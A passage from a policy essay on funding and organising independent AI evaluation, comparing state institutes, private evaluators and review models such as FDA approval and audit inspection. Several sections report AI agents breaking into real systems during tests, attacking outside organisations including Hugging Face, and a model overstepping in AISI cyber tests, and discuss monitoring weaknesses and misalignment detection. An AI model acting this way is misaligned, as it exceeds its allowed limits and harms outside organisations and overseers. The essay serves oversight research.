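One-off grants don't cover the regular upkeep that test methods need. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines organisations that evaluate AI in Africa, including Sunbird and Lelapa, and finds that project funding can pay for excellent individual evaluations but doesn't sustain a permanent team that keeps testing models as they are updated. Kenya's AI safety institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented computing power of its own. Funders should therefore pay for upkeep and access to computing power, as well as for new methods and salaries.

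The money could go through an independent non-profit instead of a government testing body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund of this kind, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would keep a list of approved evaluation methods and update it as the technology changed. Having a non-profit in charge would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money.

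The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) would give the government a larger role. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and help finance them through fees from developers that opted in. They think recent Supreme Court decisions will make federal agencies less independent and less expert, so they want Congress to secure a role for agencies in overseeing private auditors. Their main concern, that developers usually choose their own examiners, is justified. But they overstate it when they say that safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or by firms that developers choose, because AISI and evaluators that test released models without permission also provide evidence.

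The clearinghouse proposal is meant to make auditors independent, and its four main recommendations do not include a shared library of methods. But the clearinghouse would be well placed to run one. It would know which auditor was testing which model, so it could lend out secret questions for a particular audit and have a better chance of tracing a leak. The opt-in fee would suit the audits better than the library. A developer that refuses to pay gets no accredited audit, but it can still copy any method the clearinghouse publishes, so it would have little reason to help fund the library.

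An audit or test of a particular model is closer to an ordinary service than to a public good. Six specialists who spend a week on one developer's model can't spend the same week on another's, and they can refuse to start until someone pays. But everyone can use a published result, such as a finding that a model can take over a company's network. That is a reason for the public to pay for some tests and insist on publication, but results from a competent private evaluator would be just as useful to the public as results from a state institute.

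Supporters of state testing have one best reply, which is that good methods come from people who run tests. AISI uses Inspect for many of its evaluations, so its staff soon discover what the software lacks, while an agency that only awards grants might spend years funding software that nobody wants. This justifies keeping some testers in government. But Apollo and METR also learn by testing, and METR has contributed some of what it learned to Inspect. A funding agency could use that experience by asking evaluators to try a new tool on real tests before funding the next version.

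## Whether state institutes displace private evaluators or help them grow

A government that employs its own testers can reduce private testing by doing the same work or hiring the same people (crowding out). It can also increase private testing through its tools, methods, contracts or former staff (seeding). Both can happen at once, so the net effect depends on which is larger.

### How an institute could do either

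The most obvious risk to private evaluators is competition for staff. Few people can test a frontier model well, and someone who takes a job at AISI can't also work for METR. But institute staff eventually leave, and some may join or start a private evaluator, bringing experience with unreleased models that is hard to get elsewhere.

Testing time before a launch is also scarce. Several testers can use a model at once, but the developer has a limited number of engineers to help them and may cap how much each tester uses the model. If AISI keeps those engineers busy, a private evaluator gets less done in the same week. Free tools such as Inspect help private evaluators run more tests in the time they have, because they don't have to build the software themselves.

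Evaluators would compete less for time if testing started earlier and continued throughout a model's development, because they would not all need the same few days. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, arguing that a misaligned model can already cause harm during training or internal tests, so public release is no longer the important barrier.

An institute can also undercut private evaluators by testing for free. Suppose a firm would charge £400,000 for a cyber evaluation that AISI does for nothing. The developer will hire the firm only if its report adds something, such as an earlier result or a test of a different risk. The effect is limited because AISI chooses which models to examine, and a developer can't simply order a test. The institute can also pay private evaluators to write or run tests, which helps the market grow.

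Finally, a government report may have enough authority to make a private one seem unnecessary. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), security experts widely cited AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, which came out six days after Anthropic announced the model. A bank that has read those findings may not ask for a private evaluation. But an institute can also use its authority to create demand for private evaluators, by setting standards that developers need outside help to meet.

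### A pool of 200 testers

Suppose that 200 people are qualified to test frontier models, with 120 working for developers and 80 for private evaluators, and a new institute hires 50 of them. If the institute recruits from both groups in proportion, the private evaluators lose 20 people and have 60 left. If it recruits only from developers, the private evaluators lose nobody, and the number of people testing models outside the developers rises from 80 to 130.

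The result changes if the institute also trains newcomers. Suppose 20 of its staff leave each year, and it replaces them with software engineers, virologists and others who have never tested a model. The number of qualified people outside the institute rises from 150 to 170 after one year, 190 after two and 210 after three. That exceeds the original 200, but other employers have by then lost 90 person-years of work (50, 30 and 10), which they need another three years to make up.

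Private evaluators may take longer to regain their staff, depending on where people go when they leave the institute. If a quarter of them (five a year) join private evaluators, those evaluators take four years to grow back from 60 people to 80. If they all go to developers, the private evaluators stay at 60. The institute's training also adds people to the field only if they would otherwise have stayed out of it, which isn't the case for a virologist whom METR would have hired and trained anyway.

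A shortage of people also affects pay. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, modelled this for scientific research with three equations, given here in simpler notation:

*N* = *p* + *s*

*G* = *w* × *s*

*w* = f(*p*)

A fixed number of researchers, *N*, is split between *p* private jobs and *s* state jobs. The government spends its budget, *G*, on paying each state researcher the market wage, *w*. That wage falls as *p* rises, because companies fill their most valuable jobs first. When the government raises its budget, it bids researchers away from companies, so private employment must fall and pay must rise.

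Private spending on researchers, *w* × *p*, can still go up. In the example, if average pay rises by more than a third, the remaining 150 people cost more than the original 200. A study that measures only spending could then report growth even though fewer people were doing the work.

### Evidence from public research spending

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this pay effect in national household survey data on US scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994. David and Hall report Goolsbee's estimate that a 10% rise in federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay by about 2.2% in the short run, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. They infer an effect of about 1% over a longer period.

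The pay rises went mainly to people whose skills the defence programmes needed. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) lists aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers among those who gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers did not. This pattern supports Goolsbee's explanation, since a general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in both groups.

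Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30% to 50% too high, because part of the money buys higher salaries rather than more research. Companies without federal funding, such as a computer manufacturer, also have to pay their electrical engineers more because the government wants the same people.

Higher pay may lead more people to train as researchers, but David and Hall's calculations suggest that the increase would have to be large. Using Goolsbee's figures, and allowing for public research to make private researchers more productive, they found that private research employment would grow in the long run only if the elasticity of supply of researchers was more than nine times the government's share of them. A 10% pay rise would therefore have to attract over 22.5% more researchers if the government's share was 25%, as in the example of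 200 testers, but just over 4.5% more if it was 5%. David and Hall call these calculations conjectural, but the calculations show why an institute's size affects whether private evaluation grows.

The pay effect probably applies only weakly to AI testing. AISI pays staff below senior level no more than £145,000 a year (about $195,000), according to The New York Times, while AI companies have offered some of them millions. AISI isn't driving up salaries when it pays so far below the market. It is also a small buyer. The US government financed between 36% and 60% of American research during the period Goolsbee studied, whereas AISI's budget is small even compared with the evaluation partnership between Anthropic and Accenture.

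The argument about losing people applies better to AI testing, because a tester who joins AISI leaves another job empty whatever the salary. How long that job stays empty depends on how quickly newcomers can learn the work. Xander Davies leads a red team at AISI at 25, which suggests that talented people can learn some of this work faster than an aeronautical engineer can train. Work that requires expertise in pathogens takes much longer to learn.

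Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, found that public money increased private research. They used data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on more than 12,000 French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may choose to support industries that are already growing or already in trouble, which would make a simple comparison misleading. They therefore looked at changes in defence budgets after events such as the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These changes affect aerospace far more than textiles, for reasons that have little to do with either industry's prospects.

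In the international data, a 10% rise in public research funding led companies in the same industry to spend about 5% more of their own money on research the following year (95% confidence interval: about 1% to 9%). The estimate for individual French firms was 1.2%, with an interval that just includes zero. At average spending levels, the French estimate implies that each extra public euro led the firm to add about 85 cents.

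Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for the increase, and most could apply to AI evaluators. A government contract can pay for a laboratory or staff training that the company then uses on other projects. An evaluator, for example, might build a secure testing environment for AISI and later use it in work for a developer. A contract can also support a firm that banks consider too risky to lend to, and other companies may learn from the work.

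But the study counted only public money that went to private companies, so it is much more relevant to AISI's contracts than to AISI's own testing. In one check, the economists also included public funding for universities and government laboratories, and found that it had no significant effect on companies' research. They did not design the check to measure that effect, so it is only weak evidence that in-house state work neither helps nor harms private firms.

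It is also unclear how much of the extra private spending went to hiring more researchers rather than raising pay. In simple correlations across countries, research employment rose more than pay did, which is encouraging, but the estimates based on defence shocks were mostly too imprecise to confirm this. A frontier model evaluator also has only a handful of developers to sell to, whereas a defence contractor may be able to turn what it learns into civilian products for thousands of buyers.

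### Staff moves and developers' pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited many of its leaders from developers and the state. It reports that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and that its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. More than 100 technical staff come from industry, universities and non-profits, but AISI doesn't say how many come from each, which would show how many people private evaluators have lost to it.

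Christina Knight was a senior policy adviser at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) before she led machine learning safety and evaluations at Scale AI, the private company that the institute had authorised to test models. Scale gained someone who knew how a state institute approaches testing, which is a clear but small example of a state institute helping a private evaluator grow. Moves like this also call for rules on when officials may join a contractor, because an official could otherwise favour a future employer.

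In the podcast interview *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025), Knight argued that many independent researchers lack the computing power for thorough safety work, while government has the money to pay for it. If she is right, private evaluators would not have done some of the work that state institutes do. The argument is stronger for AISI than for CAISI, which has very little money.

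Most of the other moves that journalists and the institutes have reported involve developers. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, worked at the US institute before joining the board of OpenAI's foundation. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Collin Burns, who directed CAISI for four days, also came from developers. These cases suggest that institutes and private evaluators both recruit from developers, but they are a poor sample because reporters notice senior people and nobody announces that an evaluator lost a good candidate to AISI.

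Frontier developers probably take more talent from both state institutes and private evaluators than either group takes from the other. An offer of $2 million is about ten times the most that AISI can pay below senior level. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies that build them. The 70% figure overstates frontier developers' share, because the private sector includes many other employers. However, The New York Times found people at AISI who had turned down multimillion-dollar packages, but its interviews there would have missed anyone who had accepted one.

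Some staff describe their time at AISI as a government "tour of duty", which implies they expect to leave. If most then join developers, the public will have paid to train the companies' staff. That may still make models safer, but it would not help private evaluators.

AISI could hurt non-profit evaluators in particular by competing with them for staff. Few people will give up most of what they could earn to work on safety, and AISI and METR both recruit from this group. If AISI closed, some of its staff would take a developer's offer, but others would probably apply to METR. Commercial evaluators that can pay more compete for staff with developers such as OpenAI more than with AISI.

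### Contracts, grants and new firms

AISI has bought work from private evaluators since its early months. In January 2024, DSIT, the department that houses AISI, awarded a contract for cyber evaluation and related work to Pattern Labs, a security company that later renamed itself Irregular (DSIT, 2024). The contract, awarded without a competition, was worth £195,434 at first and £293,151 by April. That September, Pattern Labs won another £459,875 to find new attacks on frontier models and ways to stop them. Under the published terms, its team would meet an AISI researcher every week so each side could learn from the other (DSIT, 2024).

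Irregular went on to test OpenAI's models, as one would expect if the state had helped it grow. It might have succeeded anyway, since AISI presumably chose it because it was already good. But a government contract gives a young company money and a reference to show later customers.

In October 2024, AISI set up a fund to buy outside tests, aiming to "massively" increase the number it had. The contract to administer the fund was worth £2.3 million (DSIT, 2025). In July 2025, Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, won a £5 million contract for work on models' cyber and autonomous capabilities. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids, 13 of them from small and medium-sized organisations.

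Eighteen bids suggest that AISI had not emptied the market, although some bidders may not have been capable of the work. The market looks smaller in chemistry and biology. According to DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025), only three organisations bid for a £950,000 contract to write questions and marking guides, provide expert comparisons and support uplift studies. Deloitte, a large consulting firm, won it. With so few bidders, AISI's spending could do more to help the market grow, but AISI could also do more damage by hiring the same specialists directly.

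Smaller contracts covered surveys of safeguards, worth at least £298,000 (DSIT, *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner*, 2024), and AI risks to critical infrastructure, worth £348,959 (AISI, 2026). These seven awards add up to at least £9.6 million over two years, or roughly 8% of two years' spending at AISI's present budget. AISI has probably made other awards, and it also offers research grants of £50,000 to £200,000 through its Challenge Fund (DSIT, 2025). Some of the contract money went to Deloitte, which is not a specialist evaluator.

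Contracts draw on the same scarce people as direct hiring. If a firm assigns three engineers to AISI, they can't test a developer's model at the same time. But under a contract, the firm keeps the engineers, their software and what they have learned, and can offer them to other customers when the contract ends.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare several ways for governments to get tests developed. They judge that grants stimulate private evaluators but provide weaker quality control, while an institute that develops tests itself does not stimulate private evaluators. They also suggest that governments broker relationships between evaluators and developers. This role would suit AISI, which could use its own contacts to introduce small evaluators to developers.

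Their judgement about in-house work rests on reasoning rather than measured growth. Inspect is a partial exception, since private evaluators now rely on it. But Apollo already had its own software, so Inspect made an existing evaluator more efficient rather than creating a new one. In-house work that stays secret helps private evaluators much less, unless staff later take their skills elsewhere.

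The number of private evaluators has grown since the first state institutes opened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could list six in 2023, and the AI Evaluator Forum has 12 members, but the two counts use different definitions, so the field may not have doubled. This growth rules out severe crowding out, but without AISI the forum might have had 15 members, or only eight. Developers' spending and public concern about AI rose sharply over the same period, and either could explain the growth.

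Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. METR, Transluce and Gray Swan are all American, and the American institute, CAISI, is much smaller than Britain's AISI. This is consistent with large institutes crowding out private testers, but a simpler explanation is that most frontier developers and many of the evaluators' funders are also in the United States.

Governments have created demand by other means. The White House accord, an agreement with the president, includes a promise of external auditors that may bring private evaluators more business than any institute's standards have. CAISI's part in the accord is unclear. Find a Tender (2026) records a £10.5 million contract for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to run a Centre for AI Measurement. Part of the centre's job is to help industry develop and check new AI assurance products, but it is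 too new to have had much effect.

### Data that would tell the two apart

Evaluators have complained more about developers than about the state. In July 2026, Axios quoted evaluators on short testing windows, usage caps and rising costs, and none of them blamed an institute. This is useful evidence, though an evaluator that relies on AISI's free software or hopes for a contract has a reason not to criticise it in public. One complaint could be a sign that institutes crowd out private evaluators. Some testers share a connection with a single usage cap, so if an institute were among them, its heavy use would leave less for the others, but Axios did not identify the testers who were sharing.

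Two events in 2026 offered a rough test of whether AISI was displacing private evaluators: AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber evaluations, and the refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic that Kelly covered in September. If AISI had been using testing time that would otherwise have gone to private evaluators, those evaluators should have had longer with the models it missed. Both companies did announce more access for private evaluators that autumn. But they had promised it in September, and the accord gave them another reason to provide it, so the timing is only weak evidence that AISI had been displacing them.

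Better evidence would have to come from the organisations involved.

| | A sign of crowding out | A sign of seeding | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Institutes recruit from private evaluators and lose people to developers | Institutes recruit from outside the field, and leavers join or found evaluators | Institutes and evaluators |
| Testing time | Private testers get fewer days or lower caps when an institute tests the same model | Private testers finish more work in the same time by using the institute's tools | Developers |
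| Sales | Developers cancel paid tests that an institute will do free | Firms find new customers after a state contract | Private evaluators |
| Authority | Customers stop asking for private reports once a state report exists | Customers ask for private tests that meet a state standard | Customers and insurers |

Nobody appears to have gathered these data in one place. DSIT publishes the price of a contract and often the number of bids, but someone would have to follow the firms for several years to see whether the winners grew faster than the losers. Even if they did, the reason may be that they were better firms from the start.

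The Challenge Fund could provide a fairer comparison. If AISI scores the applications, researchers could compare applicants just above the funding cut-off with those just below it, who should be similar in most other ways. If the funded groups employed more testers than the unfunded ones two years later, that would be good evidence that state funding helps private evaluators grow, provided the extra testers were new to the field rather than hired from another evaluator.

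The effect of hiring would be easier to study. AISI and CAISI could ask each new recruit which job they would otherwise have taken, and each departing employee where they are going. If most recruits would have gone to a developer, the institutes are adding to the number of independent testers. But if most would have joined METR or Apollo, a good part of the state's testing capacity consists of people private evaluators would otherwise have hired.

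## State institutes as reviewers of tests done by others

A government can also leave testing to developers and the firms they hire, and have its own staff check the work and judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. This takes fewer public staff than testing every model, but it works only if the reviewers see enough to notice a bad test.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model failed 18 of 20 hacking tasks and concludes that it poses little cyber risk. An official could read the evidence, asking whether the tasks were the right ones and searching the transcripts for failures caused by a broken tool rather than a weak model. Alternatively, the official could rerun a sample of the tasks. If a private auditor had already checked the developer's work, the government could inspect the auditor's files instead to see whether it had done the checks it was paid to do.

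A state institute that reads another organization's test report can find weak arguments but may miss a false or incomplete record. Repeating the tests can expose a false record, but a badly designed test will probably produce the same wrong result again. Inspecting the auditors lets a small public staff cover more models than either of the other methods, although the inspectors may never test a model themselves.

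### Drug approval

In the United States, a pharmaceutical company designs, runs and pays for the trials of its own drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the evidence is good enough for the company to sell it. The company must submit its plans before it first gives the drug to people, so officials can object to a bad design before the company has results to defend. After the trials, it hands over data on individual patients. The agency's doctors and statisticians analyse the data themselves, and inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare the submitted data with patients' records.

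A drug company has to show the FDA that its drug is safe and effective, and the FDA sees the underlying data as well as the company's summary. Under similar rules, a frontier developer would hand over transcripts as well as scores, and could not release a model until officials were satisfied. Such a review would be slow by AI standards. The FDA normally takes most of a year to review a new drug, whereas outside evaluators sometimes get five days with a model.

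The FDA's review of the antibiotic Ketek shows how a review can fail even when inspectors do their job. In 2002, inspectors visited the clinic that had enrolled the most patients in a trial of about 24,000 people and found fraud. The doctor who ran the clinic later went to prison. According to David Ross, who had reviewed the drug for the FDA, managers still presented the trial to an outside advisory committee without mentioning the fraud. The agency approved Ketek in 2004, relying on other evidence, and reports of liver failure followed.

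The health department's inspector general estimated in 2007 that the FDA had inspected about 1% of clinical trial sites over the previous several years.

The trials done before the painkiller Vioxx was approved in 1999 were not designed to settle whether it caused heart attacks. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after millions of people had taken it and a later trial had confirmed the danger. Reviewers can judge only the evidence they have, and the FDA had little power to order more studies of a drug already on sale until Congress strengthened that power in 2007. A reviewer of AI models would need such power even more, because users keep finding new ways to draw abilities out of a model after its release.

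### Inspecting the auditors

American companies that sell shares to the public must hire an accounting firm to audit their accounts. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the accounting firms. It inspects the largest every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors review audits a firm has finished, whereas accreditation mostly checks a firm before it starts work.

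The inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones with a few at random, then read the working papers and question the staff rather than repeat the whole audit. The board found in 2023 that in 46% of the audits it examined, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2024 the figure was 39%. Neither figure is an estimate for all audits, because the inspectors mostly choose riskier ones. An audit can also lack evidence when the accounts are correct. But these firms are established and follow detailed standards, so it would be surprising if new AI auditors with few standards did better.

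KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired staff from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. Some KPMG partners used the lists to improve their files before the inspectors arrived, and the firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A state institute that recruits from evaluators, and loses staff to them, would run the same risk of leaks.

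Chinese authorities also kept the board from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade. They allowed full inspections in 2022, after Congress threatened to remove those firms' clients from American stock exchanges. An AI inspector would want a similar threat, such as refusing to accept audits from any firm that withheld its files.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

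METR is not a state body, but its work with Anthropic is the best public example of an outsider reviewing a developer's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its eight main claims include that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, so they could not do much harm unnoticed, and that severe misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is very unlikely. Other claims concern monitoring and other safeguards that might stop a misaligned model in time.

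In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had seen more in earlier rounds. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also provided internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff.

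Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. That reason stops holding as models improve, and a reader who saw only the word "agree" would not know this.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This criticism is damaging because a pass is weak evidence of alignment unless a misaligned model would probably have failed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that 95% of well-aligned models pass a set of tests. If 80% of misaligned models also pass, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 8.6%. If just 10% of them pass, it falls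 to about 1.2%. The developer can report the same pass in both cases, so the reviewer has to work out how often a misaligned model would pass.

The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case, the withheld material did not reverse the conclusion about risk, but it made that conclusion depend more on the models' limited abilities.

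Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made only small changes after the company's comments.

Redaction mattered much more in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and METR had much deeper access this time. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing what was missing. Anthropic had said in October that it wanted evaluators to share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions, but on this subject the public received far more conclusions than evidence.

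Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "roughly two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

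A state reviewer with legal powers could have demanded the evidence and might have published more of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison fails on Gyges's point about revocable access, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors when it dislikes their questions.

### The powers of the EU AI Office

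The European Union has come closest to giving a public reviewer that kind of authority. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks whether they have done so. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if these are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing and require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 covers corrective measures, up to withdrawing a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or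 €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need approval from the Commission's AI Office before releasing a model, whereas the FDA must approve a product before its release.

The AI Office has mainly used its power to request information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the earliest formal requests to 24 August. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most serious category, had to answer extra questions. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and some concerned copyright rather than safety.

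The summer's incidents were a harder case for the AI Office. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that it had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

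By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews story, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act applies. One difficulty is that its duties apply to models on the EU market, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

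There is no public sign that by early December the AI Office had used Article 92 to test a model or had fined anyone. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, so it may be preparing to test models. Its main limit could be staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the responsible unit at 36 people, roughly one for each company that received a request in August. That is enough to read documents and follow up a few suspicious ones, but fully evaluating every frontier model would require many more people or many outside experts.

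### How much a spot check can catch

Repeating a sample of tests costs less than repeating them all, but small samples miss a lot. Suppose a developer reports 100 tests, five of which are wrong, and the reviewer repeats ten chosen at random. The reviewer finds nothing only if all five wrong tests are among the 90 left alone. The chance of that is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 ≈ 0.58

so the reviewer finds at least one error about 42% of the time. The table gives the chance for other cases, assuming that a repeat always exposes a wrong test.

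| Tests repeated, out of 100 | 1 wrong | 5 wrong | 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% | 68% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 90% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 45 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Repeating ten of the 100 tests is therefore a decent way to catch a careless developer, but it will probably miss a single false result. Even if all ten repeats confirm the original results, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that fewer than 25 of the 100 are wrong.

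A spot check may still deter cheating. A developer that falsifies one test faces a 10% chance of discovery, so the penalty has to be more than ten times what it gains by cheating. If it falsifies five tests, a penalty of just under two and a half times the gain is enough. Fines of up to 3% of turnover could reach the tenfold level in many cases, but an institute that can only publish a complaint probably could not impose a penalty that large.

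Choosing which tests to repeat by risk can be much more likely to find an error than choosing at random. Suppose the reviewer picks out 20 tests where mistakes are likely, and these include four of the five errors. Repeating ten of the 20 finds at least one error about 96% of the time. However, a developer may guess which tests look risky and take more care over them, so it makes sense to add a few random ones, as the audit inspectors do, and to keep the list secret.

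In practice, a repeat won't expose every wrong test. Scores vary between runs, and the reviewer may be less skilled than the developer at getting the model to perform well. If a repeat exposes a wrong test only 70% of the time, the 42% falls to about 31%.

The calculation is also valid only if the developer's list is complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. A random sample of the original 141,000 could not have included the fourth incident. Anthropic found it because it had to prepare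 records for an outsider, which is an argument for making developers list every test they ran before a reviewer chooses which to examine.

### Whether reviewers keep the skill to judge

The main objection to this arrangement is that people who only read other people's tests slowly lose the ability to tell a good one from a bad one. The FAA's failure to understand new software on the Boeing 737 MAX suggests that this can leave a regulator unable to understand what it reviews.

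Drug approval seems to be a counterexample, since FDA reviewers have remained capable for decades without normally running the large trials they judge. But they work with mature methods, such as randomized trials, and every company submits evidence in a similar form. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured claims about the risk of losing control of a model that an outsider could verify, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. In her view, the science does not yet support talk of auditing and verifying. If so, an AI reviewer needs more practical experience than a drug reviewer, because it has no established rules to follow.

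Defenders of the reviewer model reply that an institute keeps its testing skills by repeating a sample of the tests. If five developers each made four major releases a year and the institute repeated ten tests per release, it would run 200 tests a year. If each test took one person two weeks, this would occupy around nine full-time staff, a quarter of a unit the size of the AI Office's.

A reviewer who repeats a test by running the developer's script on the developer's servers learns whether the developer reported the result honestly, and little else. To learn whether the model could do better, the reviewer has to try other prompts and tools, and sometimes write a new test. This is ordinary evaluation on a smaller scale, so the reply works only if the reviewer also does some testing.

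In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR could tell from careful reading alone that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including the results of its own evaluations. A reviewer without a testing programme would have known that the argument was weak but might not have known whether its conclusion was true.

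Reviewers can also hire experienced people instead of building up the experience themselves. Audit inspectors often come from accounting firms, and an AI institute could borrow staff from METR or Apollo Research for a year at a time. The KPMG affair is a reason to keep such people away from their former employers' files and to limit what they can take with them when they leave.

### A reviewer among other regulators

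The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in 2024 that AISI should become part of a wider regulatory system, with legal powers behind it. It wanted evaluations that served the regulators responsible for particular uses of AI, because a test of a model on its own is weak evidence of whether a product built on it is safe for a hospital or a bank.

A reviewing institute is well suited to supporting the regulators of individual industries. A medicines regulator knows which mistakes would hurt patients but may employ nobody who can tell whether a developer tested its model properly. Britain's AISI could check the developer's evidence and tell the regulator what the tests had and had not covered, and the regulator would decide what to allow. The arrangement is weaker for dangers that are not specific to one industry, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its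 developer's control. Some body would still need the power to act on those dangers, and Britain has not given AISI that power.

An institute that supplies test methods is also in an awkward position as a reviewer. If a developer runs its tests on Inspect, using tasks that AISI helped to write, AISI will be partly judging its own work and may overlook a fault in it. Publishing the method helps, and so does a review by another party. After AISI's cyber-testing incident in July, Anthropic reviewed the nine runs in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, on the same day that an independent report appeared on AISI's website. Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret its model's behaviour, and AISI in how they interpret its test, so each had a reason to look for mistakes that the other might prefer to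 ignore.

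## Who should pay: taxes, developer fees or hired auditors

Testing costs money whether officials run the tests or check others' work, and anyone who can stop the payments can put pressure on the tester. Taxpayers can fund a state institute, or developers can pay the state a fee or hire auditors themselves.

### Who can cut the money

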